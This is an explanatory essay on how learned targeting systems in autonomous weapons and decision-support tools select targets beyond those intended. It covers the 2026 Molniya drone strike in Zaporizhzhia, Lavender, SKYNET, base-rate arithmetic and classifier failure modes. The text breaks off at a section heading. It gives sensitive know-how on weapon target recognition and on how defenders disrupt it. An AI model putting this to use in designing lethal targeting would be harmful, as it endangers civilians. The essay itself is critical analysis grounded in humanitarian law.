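# How learned targeting systems extend beyond their intended targets, and why exclusions are hard to verify

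## How a learned targeting system decides what to attack

A learned targeting system is software that selects or proposes targets using a rule learned from examples rather than written by hand. Armed forces use such software in autonomous weapons and in decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the learned rule determines what it attacks. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. In both cases, the makers and users intend the system to select some things and never select others, but the learned rule may not match those intentions, and mismatches are hard to find before the system is used.

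On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza, summarises the main account of the strike, an investigation that *The New York Times* published on 24 August. Operators reportedly sent the drone to the petrol station, and on-board software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the point of attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone never reached that point because it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

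Part of the evidence for this comes from drones that Ukrainian specialists recovered, which had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The modules were not encrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images that the drone could use to hold its course and the code that listed the kinds of object it was to recognise and attack. Reports differ on which drones the modules came from. Meduza describes the module in the drone that struck the city, Tom's Hardware describes modules from the attack and from intact test drones, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes computers in the wreckage of other drones. The *Times* article does not mention the wreckage of the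 drone that killed the three people.

The rest is reasonable inference. No person appears to have steered the drone, since it had a computer but no antennas, and the group of about six in which it flew gave off no radio signals. It was probably heading for propane tanks, judging from the list of object types and what stands at a petrol station, though Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* calls the tanks only the most likely choice. None of these accounts describes a log of what the software had selected in its last seconds. Nearly all the evidence also comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported three days before the strike that autonomous Molniyas were in mass use there, but its source was an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister.

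Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. There may well have been earlier victims. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as likely fully autonomous and mentions civilian casualties from its use.

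Nothing in this evidence shows that the software went beyond the category its makers intended. If they wanted it to aim at propane tanks and it did, the recognition worked as planned, and three people died because the aircraft flew into a building. Whether anyone may attack a petrol station in a city is a question for the people who chose the category. Even with access to the computer, the investigators could read only a list of kinds of object to target, according to these accounts. An entry such as "propane tank" shows what the makers intended, but not whether the same software would also aim at a water boiler or a milk tanker.

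### From sensor data to a selected target

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, describes a single process shared by all weapons that find their own targets. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the analysis gives a certain result. A gunner who fires at a map reference decides where and when the shell lands, whereas the user of a sensor-driven weapon decides what kind of target to strike, and the sensor data determine the exact place and time within the area and period the user has allowed. Naval mines, certain guided missiles and missile-defence systems already work this way.

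In a learned system the analysis has several steps. Take a drone with a camera:

1. Each video frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel.
2. The software converts the grid into features, which are further numbers that respond to edges, curves, textures and the way they are arranged. In a neural network, the usual kind of model for images, nobody picks these features by hand; they come out of training.
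3. From the features the software computes a score for each category on its list. The score expresses how well a patch of the frame fits the category, by the measure that training produced.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that the makers or users set. In symbols, if x is the input and s(x) its score, the system treats x as a target when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold.
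5. If several things pass, a further rule selects among them, for instance by taking the highest score or the nearest object.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missing intended targets and attacking other objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a propane tank in the open scores 0.95, another half hidden behind a lorry scores 0.82, and a water tank next to them scores 0.88. With a threshold of 0.80, all three count as targets. Raising it to 0.90 excludes the water tank but also the hidden propane tank. No threshold includes both propane tanks and excludes the water tank, because the water tank's score lies between theirs. To separate them, the makers would have to change the scores through more or different training. The score also doesn't reflect who owns a tank or who is standing beside it, unless the makers have added some way of detecting that.

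For an autonomous weapon, people choose the categories, training images and threshold, and later the area and time of launch, all before this sequence begins. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Hindustan Times reports the ICRC as saying that the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines them in almost the same words. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, also covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". States agreed on a later text in September 2026 but did not publish it immediately.

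Most machine vision on drones in Ukraine has been used only to track targets chosen by a person. An operator finds and designates a target, and the learned software stays locked on it for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. At Zaporizhzhia, the software reportedly had to find a target of the right kind itself. The two kinds of drone can look identical from a distance and have the same airframe, camera and computer.

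In a decision-support system, a person reviews the system's selections before a strike. The best-known examples are the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel, which generate and rank targets for human approval, according to reports by *+972 Magazine* and the *Guardian*. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Decision-support software can process records about a person instead of an image, using the same steps of features, score and threshold. The person who approves the proposals can stop a wrongful selection, which is the system's choice of something it should have left out. But this person normally sees only the candidates that scored high enough to appear, so the learned rule determines which people and objects come up for a decision.

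### The target profile and the intended target set

A targeting system's intended target set is the people or objects that its makers and users mean it to select. Its target profile is the set of conditions on sensor or other data under which it actually treats something as a target.

Moyes explains the difference with landmines. A common type of anti-personnel mine contains a spring, and a weight of more than 10 kg compresses it far enough to set off the charge. The treaties define the weapon by its purpose, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but its profile is "more than 10 kg". A soldier meets that condition, and so do a child, a goat and a car. An anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kg. This narrower profile excludes nearly everyone on foot, but a tractor or a school bus will set off the mine just as an armoured vehicle will. Each mine's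 only sensor measures pressure, so its makers can express a target only as an amount of pressure.

A mine that kills a goat has not malfunctioned, because nothing in its mechanism distinguishes goats from soldiers. That distinction exists only in the plans of the people who laid it. A similar gap between intent and mechanism came up in talks on anti-vehicle mines, where some states worried about "sensitive fuzes" because a fuze that reacts to too little weight makes an anti-vehicle mine behave much like an anti-personnel mine, whatever its makers call it.

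Better sensors allow narrower profiles. If a weapon responds to the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship, almost nothing else may fit its profile. But a very narrow profile misses real targets whose data do not match closely enough, which gives makers and users a reason to widen it. A wider profile catches more of the intended targets but also more of everything else, so the user has to control more strictly where and when the weapon operates.

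How much the surplus matters depends on the surroundings. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If the weapon strikes once and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in its area, the chance of hitting a military one is m / (m + c), where m and c are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles present. With two armoured vehicles and eighteen cars, that chance is one in ten. The commander cannot weigh the likely harm without knowing that ordinary cars also fit the profile. Moyes therefore warns against testing the weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. Such a test covers only the part of the profile that overlaps with the intended target set, while wrongful selections come from the rest.

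### When nobody wrote the profile down

A learned system's scores and threshold determine which inputs count as targets, but nobody has written that target profile down, whereas a mine's profile can be stated in one line from its specification. The makers collected examples, labeled them and ran a procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its scores agreed with the labels. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the typical training material as thousands of images for broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". The makers can later inspect the examples, the labels and the adjusted numbers, but the numbers don't include a written description such as "white cylinder with rounded ends".

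Moyes noted that it may be impossible for a commander, or anyone else, to work out which characteristics of an object trigger recognition, and that objects that trigger it wrongly may look nothing like the target to a human eye. An engineer can run the system on an image to find out how it responds to that image. But a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Most of these are noise that no camera will ever produce, but the rest are still far more than anyone could go through. With a mine triggered by weight, by contrast, weighing any object is enough to tell whether it would set the mine off.

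The training examples matter so much because they are the main link between the profile and what its makers intended. They show certain tanks, from certain heights, in certain light and certain countries, some many times and others once or twice. The training distribution is this range of situations and how often each occurs. Engineers speak of distribution shift when the situations in use differ from those in training or testing, such as when a model trained on summer photographs is used in snow. Opponents can also cause a shift on purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition, in the hope that the software will miss the tanks. Changes in appearance can also raise the score of something harmless above the threshold.

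A model generalises when it applies what it learned from its training examples to new inputs. A learned targeting system would be useless without this, because no petrol station will exactly match a training photograph. The angle, shadows and rust will differ, and the model must still give the station a high score. It therefore has to treat some differences as unimportant, and the examples only partly determine which. Suppose every propane tank in the training images was a white cylinder on its side, and nothing else in them was. The rules "white cylinder on its side" and "propane tank" would then fit the examples equally well, so the agreement between scores and labels would give no reason to prefer the rule the makers intended. A model that learned the first rule would appear to work, because it would give high scores to propane tanks it had never seen, but it would also give high scores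 to white water tanks lying on their sides.

So the makers cannot stop the system from extending to unintended targets by switching generalisation off. They can try to steer how it generalises by adding more varied examples and counter-examples, such as water tanks labelled "not a target". Each addition settles the cases it covers and those the model treats as similar.

All this assumes that the profile stays fixed after training, but a system could also keep adjusting it in the field. Moyes would prohibit that, because the weapon would no longer be using the profile that the commander assessed before launch.

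### What the system must leave out

Most of the limits on a targeting system come from the law of armed conflict, particularly Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits attacks that strike both kinds without distinction. Soldiers who have surrendered or been incapacitated by wounds are no longer lawful targets, and medical units have special protection. Under the rule of precaution, Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its object is neither civilian nor specially protected, and to take care to keep incidental harm to civilians low. In case of doubt, a person counts as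 a civilian. These duties bind people, and lawyers dispute who has to do the verifying when software picks the target.

An exclusion is a requirement that the system never select a stated category, place or status. Moyes writes the general form as a target profile of x, unless y or z is nearby. He objects that this reverses the legal presumption that a thing is civilian until there is evidence to the contrary, because everything that matches x is a target until the system detects something that exempts it. This puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable. The weight of that burden depends on what the system would have to detect, and exclusions fall into four kinds on that basis.

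Some exclusions forbid attacks on a class of object, such as people or buses. The system can apply these the same way it applies target categories, by extracting features, computing a score and comparing the score with a threshold. These exclusions also share a weakness with target categories, because nobody specified the boundaries of the learned profile. Someone lying under a blanket may fall outside the profile of "person".

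Legal status is harder to recognise because it often doesn't affect how something looks. Two pickup trucks of the same make and colour differ in status if one carries ammunition and the other vegetables. A house is a civilian object until soldiers start firing from it. Moyes doubts that sensors could detect any reliable marker of a combatant, because people move in and out of that role and civilians may dress or behave like combatants.

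Exclusions based on location, such as the grounds of a hospital or everything beyond a certain river, seem the easiest because the weapon needs only a correct map and its own position, not the ability to recognize what it sees. But when jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone may have to find its position by matching camera pictures to stored terrain images, as the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia apparently could. The exclusion then depends on image matching.

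The last group of exclusions depends on circumstance. A soldier who is a lawful target becomes protected when he raises his hands to surrender, even though his uniform and location are the same. A lawful target may also become unlawful to attack if a family walks up to it. To respect such exclusions, a system would have to detect events and surroundings as well as the object itself. This can be feasible in a controlled setting. Moyes thinks it is manageable for a ship's missile-defence system to cease fire when radar shows an aircraft about to cross its line of fire, because few kinds of protected thing can appear there and they do so in predictable ways. On a street, protected people and objects are more varied and less predictable.

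An ambulance is protected because of its medical use, though the phrase "never an ambulance" makes it sound like an object class. Many types of vehicle can serve as ambulances, and their markings are more or less visible depending on dirt, light and angle. If developers train the exclusion on white vans with red crosses, it may protect only those vans and leave a grey van with a stretcher in the back inside the target profile, even if the safeguard that enforces the exclusion works correctly.

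## Training labels that define the target too broadly

An exclusion trained only on white vans with red crosses protects too few ambulances. With target categories, the more dangerous mistake is to include too much. If the people who prepare the training data label some people the law protects as targets, a model can reproduce those labels perfectly on new data and still select people it should leave out, because the labels already covered more than the intended target set.

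### From a legal category to a score

Several steps create the gap, and they are easiest to follow when the targets are people and the data are records of what they do. The first step is the legal definition of a target. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, are lawful targets, as is anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about who counts as a member, for instance whether a cook does, and no surveillance record has a field for membership.

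Each person in a training set must be labelled yes or no, so somebody has to write a working definition of a category such as "Hamas operative". Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes an intelligence officer who asked whether that category includes a man who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it in various ways, or one who has since left. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that definitions this broad would make a targeting tool more likely to pick out civilians. The warning is conditional because Human Rights Watch had no access to the training data.

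Analysts then go through their files and label people who meet the definition. No sensor detects membership of an armed group, so the software relies on proxies, which are things that surveillance does record and that tend to go with membership. Yossi Sariel, then the head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, suggested several in a 2021 book about building a "target machine": being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Civilians in a bombarded city also lose phones and move house. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the hypothetical case of someone who becomes a "target" for having gone to the same school as an enemy fighter. Finally, the software scores people by how closely their proxies resemble those of the labelled people.

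L is the set of people whom the law allows an attacker to target, and D is the set who meet the working definition. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would select exactly D, so it would wrongfully select everyone in D who is outside L. More training on the same labels would only raise those people's scores. The proxies then add people outside D whose records resemble those of people in D.

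Human Rights Watch believes, based on a February 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer, that the Israeli tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, analysts label some people as members and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm then looks for what distinguishes the few labelled people from the rest, who include both civilians and undiscovered members. The training data therefore include no confirmed civilians, and if an analyst reviewed a police officer's file and decided that he was not a target, the data do not record that decision. Statisticians can estimate error rates from such data under certain assumptions, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh on the method when it calls the result largely guesswork. But a common assumption is that the labelled members are typical of all members, and this does not hold when the list includes people who are not members.

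### Lavender

Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officially, it was meant to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The developers supplied data on known operatives, and the software searched for the same features in surveillance records covering most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

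The most important claim here comes from one person, who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender. He said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, who do rescue and emergency work. He did not consider them militants. He also saw that including them would harm people who were not on the list. A civil defence worker is a civilian with an unusual job, whose phone record may show calls to hospitals and colleagues at all hours and trips to places that have just been attacked. Training on such records raises the scores of others who phone and travel in the same way.

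Other sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. The namesakes and second-hand phones are mix-ups between records, which an analyst could catch by checking identities. A police officer flagged under his own name and with his own phone is harder to explain. His records may have looked like a militant's, or the definition may have covered him from the start. Abraham's account supports both explanations, because a senior officer he calls B. said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

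The officers could also change the size of the list without changing the definition. B. said that on days when they had run out of people with high enough ratings, they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number kept changing. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the labelled examples less closely, but it doesn't change the examples themselves, as widening the definition does.

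The reported error rate of about 10% comes from a check roughly two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found the system 90% accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved its sweeping use. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, so the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, writes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the error rate stayed the same while the threshold and the definition changed.

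What the checkers counted as correct matters far more than sampling error, which is about three and a half percentage points either way for a sample of 300. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian. B. took the 10% to be people outside the military wing, which is a stricter reading than "affiliation with Hamas". If the checkers counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as correct, the share of people the law protected was higher than 10%, and nobody measured it.

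The IDF deny most of this. They told the *Guardian* that they use no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that the Lavender database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the only check on a supposed junior militant was whether the voice was a man's.

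The denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had already said in public. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports a 2023 talk by "Colonel Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the military had previously incriminated, and said it had helped to find commanders of Hamas missile units in 2021. This is a learned system that extends a list of labelled examples. He did not call it Lavender, and Human Rights Watch allows that it may be another tool built on the same technology. So it is well established that such a tool existed. The evidence for how the army used it after October 2023 comes from the anonymous officers, and only one of them described the loose labels. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence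 institute RUSI, rightly notes that outsiders cannot settle the reported claims without full access to the systems.

Later reporting has narrowed the dispute a little. In the Associated Press report *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, published in February 2025, the Israeli military accepts that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and maintains that the tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". Sources told the agency that it is extremely hard to tell when AI has caused an error, because officers combine its output with so much other intelligence. After a strike in Lebanon in November 2023 killed three girls and their grandmother in a car, an Israeli intelligence officer could say only that the mistake might have arisen at any point, from an old record that flagged the wrong house to a strike on the wrong vehicle. Investigators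 who start from the deaths will rarely be able to trace an error back to the training labels. Critics have meanwhile shifted their attention from errors to the system's design. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Kurz (2026) interviews the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law.

### SKYNET

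An older American programme is easier to examine because its developers' figures leaked. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The analysts started with seven phones, identified by number and SIM card, that they attributed to couriers for the group's senior leaders. They wanted to find phones that "behave similarly" among the roughly 55 million seen in Pakistan that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

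The software compared about 80 features of travel and phone use. The couriers' phones, for example, had connected to more cell towers than a typical Pakistani phone. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), an analysis by the technology site Ars Technica reposted on Gorilla Radio Blog, reports that the system treated switching a phone off or swapping its SIM card as a sign of evasion. It also reports that the system worked out who travelled together and who stayed overnight with friends. Despite the analysis's title, the slides do not show that anyone died because of a score. They describe a way of finding people of interest, and "courier" is an intelligence category that does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful.

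Seven examples are very few, so the analysts looked for more. They searched one office's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the phone numbers that appeared in them, and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Labelling by keyword can pick up a courier's brother or landlord as well as the courier, since their numbers may appear in the same reports. The travel filter also makes the labelling partly circular, because travel was one of the things the software used to recognise couriers.

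The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that he often went to conflict areas to report. A journalist who goes to meet militants can leave much the same trail of cell towers as a courier who carries their messages. The slide also lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. If the denial is true, his score was a false alarm. The analysts still presented it among their findings because it agreed with the label the agency had already given him.

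They tested the model by holding back each of the seven phones in turn, training it on the other six and checking whether it found the missing one. For comparison, they drew phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. At a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. With the extra examples from the keyword search, the rate fell to 0.008%. A more legible copy of the results table from the American Civil Liberties Union confirms both rates and the 50% miss rate.

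Applied to the whole population, the two rates give:

- 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 phones wrongly flagged
- 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 phones wrongly flagged

Nextgov and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both arrive at the first figure. If each phone has one owner, these are also numbers of people. If Pakistan had 1,000 real couriers, which is a generous assumption, the model would find 500 of them. About one in 200 flagged phones would then belong to a courier at the higher false-alarm rate, and about one in ten at the lower rate. The lower rate, 0.008%, is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms in a test of 100,000 phones. A count that small is compatible with anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across the population.

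Both rates are averages over random phones, most of which belong to people who live nothing like couriers. Journalists, lorry drivers and travelling traders must have a higher rate if the features work as intended, but the slides give no separate figure for them. The slides do show that error rates depend on the comparison group. An earlier, simpler detector had error rates of 10 to 20% in its first experiments and did "much worse" against phones that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

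The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning under the agency's surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. This suggests that the model had picked up something real about whom the NSA watched. But "under surveillance" is another label that the agency assigned, and it is a broader category than "courier". Popular Science also cautions that the slides are old and that nobody outside the agency knows how it later refined or used the method.

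### When real targets are rare

What makes a rate of 0.18% so damaging is the size of the population it applies to. The same arithmetic governs a camera looking for vehicles. Let d be the share of military trucks that a detector finds and f the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags. With m military trucks and c civilian vehicles in view, the share of its alarms that are correct is

d × m / (d × m + f × c)

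A detector that finds 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles might be moved from a balanced test to two emptier battlefields.

| Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row, but the base rate (the proportion of real targets among everything the detector examines) changes. To make 90% of the alarms correct in the last row, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01% without missing any more trucks. A commander whose supplier reports "95% detection, 1% false alarms" therefore can't work out what share of the alarms will be correct without an estimate of the base rate on the road.

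Unlike a false-positive rate, Lavender's 90% already reflects the base rate in Gaza, because the staff sampled people whom the system had marked. If 3,700 of some 2.3 million residents were wrongly selected, the false-positive rate was about 0.16%, or one civilian in 600, close to SKYNET's higher figure. The 90% also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff did the check. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, who are normally less likely to be militants.

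All these calculations use the labels to determine what counts as an error. Suppose the trainers had labelled every olive-green lorry "military", including those of the forestry service. The detector would flag the forestry lorries too, and they would appear in the table as correct alarms.

### Why a test on the same labels cannot reveal the fault

Developers normally set aside part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest and measure how often its outputs match the held-out labels. This shows whether the model can handle new examples or has only memorised its training data, but it cannot show whether the labels were right, because the labels are the standard of comparison.

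In a hypothetical test set, 1,000 people are labelled "operative", of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are rescue workers. A model that flags all 1,000 finds 100% of the labelled targets. A second model, which has somehow learned the distinction that the law requires, flags only the 800 fighters and scores 80%. The developers will naturally choose the first model, or adjust the second until it flags the rescue workers too. The test therefore not only misses the fault but also gives developers a reason to remove the correct behaviour. A larger test set labelled the same way would have the same problem.

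Human review of a model's output can correct for an overly broad training label only if the reviewers use a different standard. Lavender's manual check was independent of the software, but if the staff checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, they used the same broad category that, according to one source, had entered the training data.

Labels can also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that analysts had questioned the school's classification in a US target database years earlier and that nobody corrected it. The Pentagon had made no official statement when they wrote, and AI's role remains unconfirmed. But if developers had tested a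 targeting model against that database, selecting the school would have counted as a success.

To find such faults, someone has to judge a sample of cases against the legal category, using evidence from outside the training records. A closer photograph may be enough for a lorry, but establishing a person's role in an armed group takes the slow intelligence work that the software was meant to replace. B. told Abraham that the army wanted an automatic system for junior operatives because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were.

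## Recognition errors on objects and conditions missing from training

Even if developers labelled every training example correctly, the labels would cover only the cases in the training data. In use, a targeting system encounters weather, camera angles and vehicles that are absent from that data or rare in it. Engineers call these out-of-distribution inputs.

Some images unlike the training data show a familiar object under changed conditions, such as a military truck covered in snow or seen from directly above. Others show an object that belongs to no category on the system's list. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, calls the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift.

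Objects and conditions missing from training can call for opposite responses. The system should still treat an olive military truck as military when snow turns it partly white, but it should stop treating a truck as a target when part of it is painted white with a red cross. Both change the truck's colour. If the training data includes neither, the model has no examples showing which change matters.

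Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville argue that only new classes matter in practice, because a good classifier should cope with changed conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that researchers are still working on that problem, which suggests that such classifiers don't yet exist, and the military evidence supports their reply.

### Why an unknown object still gets a class

A classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures of military trucks, tanks and artillery pieces may mistake an ambulance for a military truck, because features such as wheels, a separate cab and a long box-shaped body raise the score for that class. The red cross may have little effect, because the three classes differ in enough other ways that the network could learn to tell them apart without responding to it.

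Say the raw scores are 4 for truck, 1 for tank and 0 for artillery. Most classifiers convert raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

share of class i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

| Class | Raw score | e^(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
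| Tank | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Artillery | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The ambulance comes out as a military truck with a score of 94%. With a threshold of 90%, it is inside the target profile.

The three classes' shares always add up to 100%, whatever is in the picture. The formula uses only the differences between the raw scores, so subtracting ten from each, which gives −6, −9 and −10, leaves the truck's share at 94%. An object that fits all three classes badly can therefore get the same percentage as a perfect military truck, as long as it fits "truck" less badly than the others. Rainey and colleagues ran 7,200 photographs of small objects and 7,200 images of random noise through radar classifiers with ten vehicle classes. They could not report accuracy for these images because none of the ten classes was correct, but each image still had a highest-scoring class.

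The 94% is therefore at best the probability that the object is a military truck given that it is a military truck, a tank or an artillery piece. To get the probability that the label is correct, one would have to multiply by the probability that the object belongs to any of those three classes. If half the objects that look like this on a particular road are ambulances, delivery vans or other vehicles outside those classes, the result is 0.94 × 0.5, or 47%. The classifier has no estimate of the second factor.

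Even the conditional reading holds only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the cases it scores at 94% are correct. Training often pushes scores too high, because the usual procedure keeps rewarding a larger share for the correct class even after that class ranks first. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the truck's share to 99.7%. Engineers can correct for this by shrinking all the raw scores by a factor chosen on held-out data. Halving the original scores would lower the ambulance's truck share to 74%, below the threshold, but it would do the same for a real military truck with the same raw scores. The factor is also chosen using familiar images, so the correction may not work on unfamiliar ones.

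Developers can add a fourth class, "none of these", and train it on cars, cows and houses, which helps with those objects. But the model has to learn this class from examples too, so it will still classify an ambulance as a truck if the ambulance looks more like the military trucks than like anything in the "none" examples. Developers can also drop softmax and score each class separately. This allows all the scores for an ambulance to be low, though no training example has made that likely. Adding pictures of ambulances would help with ambulances, but not with fire engines or mobile libraries. Some developers add a separate detector to flag unfamiliar inputs, but this has problems too.

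Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a public demonstration in October 2020, in which an executive of a military sensor company presented software that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The executive's claim about distinguishing vehicles did not cover people or trees. Nobody has published the cause of the error, so it may or may not have been due to classes missing from training.

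That error at least appeared on screen before anyone used the software in combat. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on data problems in autonomous systems for the UN's disarmament research institute, is more worried about errors that testing never reveals. In the article's example, an infrared sensor picks up the heat of several radiators standing close together, and the system classifies them as a group of people. Soldiers who know that their system confuses trees with people can watch for that error, but they wouldn't think to watch for radiators.

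### Shortcuts

Some failures under changed conditions happen because a model learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, which may not be the object itself. If most pictures of tanks show them on sand and most pictures of tractors show them on grass, the model can learn to treat sand as a sign of a tank. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on held-out images from the same collection because they have the same backgrounds. It fails when a tank is on grass and, more dangerously, when a tractor is on sand, because the model can then mistake the tractor for a tank.

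A classifier can make the same mistake with radar images. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the best-known public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Each image shows a vehicle, its radar shadow and the speckled echo of the surrounding ground, called clutter. If each type of vehicle had been imaged on its own patch of ground, a classifier could do well by learning the patches rather than the vehicles.

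Researchers can test whether a model relies on the background by removing the part of the image that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) calls this data ablation. If a model still gives the Arctic as a polar bear's home after someone has covered up the bear, it was using the snow. Similarly, if a targeting system's classifier still reports a tank after someone has covered up the vehicle, it has learned something about the places where tanks stood in its training images.

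Rainey and colleagues found a related effect when they trained classifiers on computer-simulated copies of MSTAR images, which have plainer backgrounds than the real ones. Classifiers trained on the clean simulations got only 11 to 26% of real images right, with ten classes to choose from and almost the same viewing angle. When the team added so much random noise to the training images that a person could hardly make out the vehicles, accuracy on the same real images rose to between 73 and 92%. They presume that heavy noise makes a classifier less sensitive to background and to individual pixels. This is plausible, but they did not test it by covering up the vehicles, and noise may have helped for other reasons.

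Ablation can find a shortcut that someone has already thought of, such as one based on the background. Shortcuts based on image compression, the time of day or how an analyst cropped the pictures are much harder to guess, and covering the vehicle may not remove them.

### Many rules with the same test score

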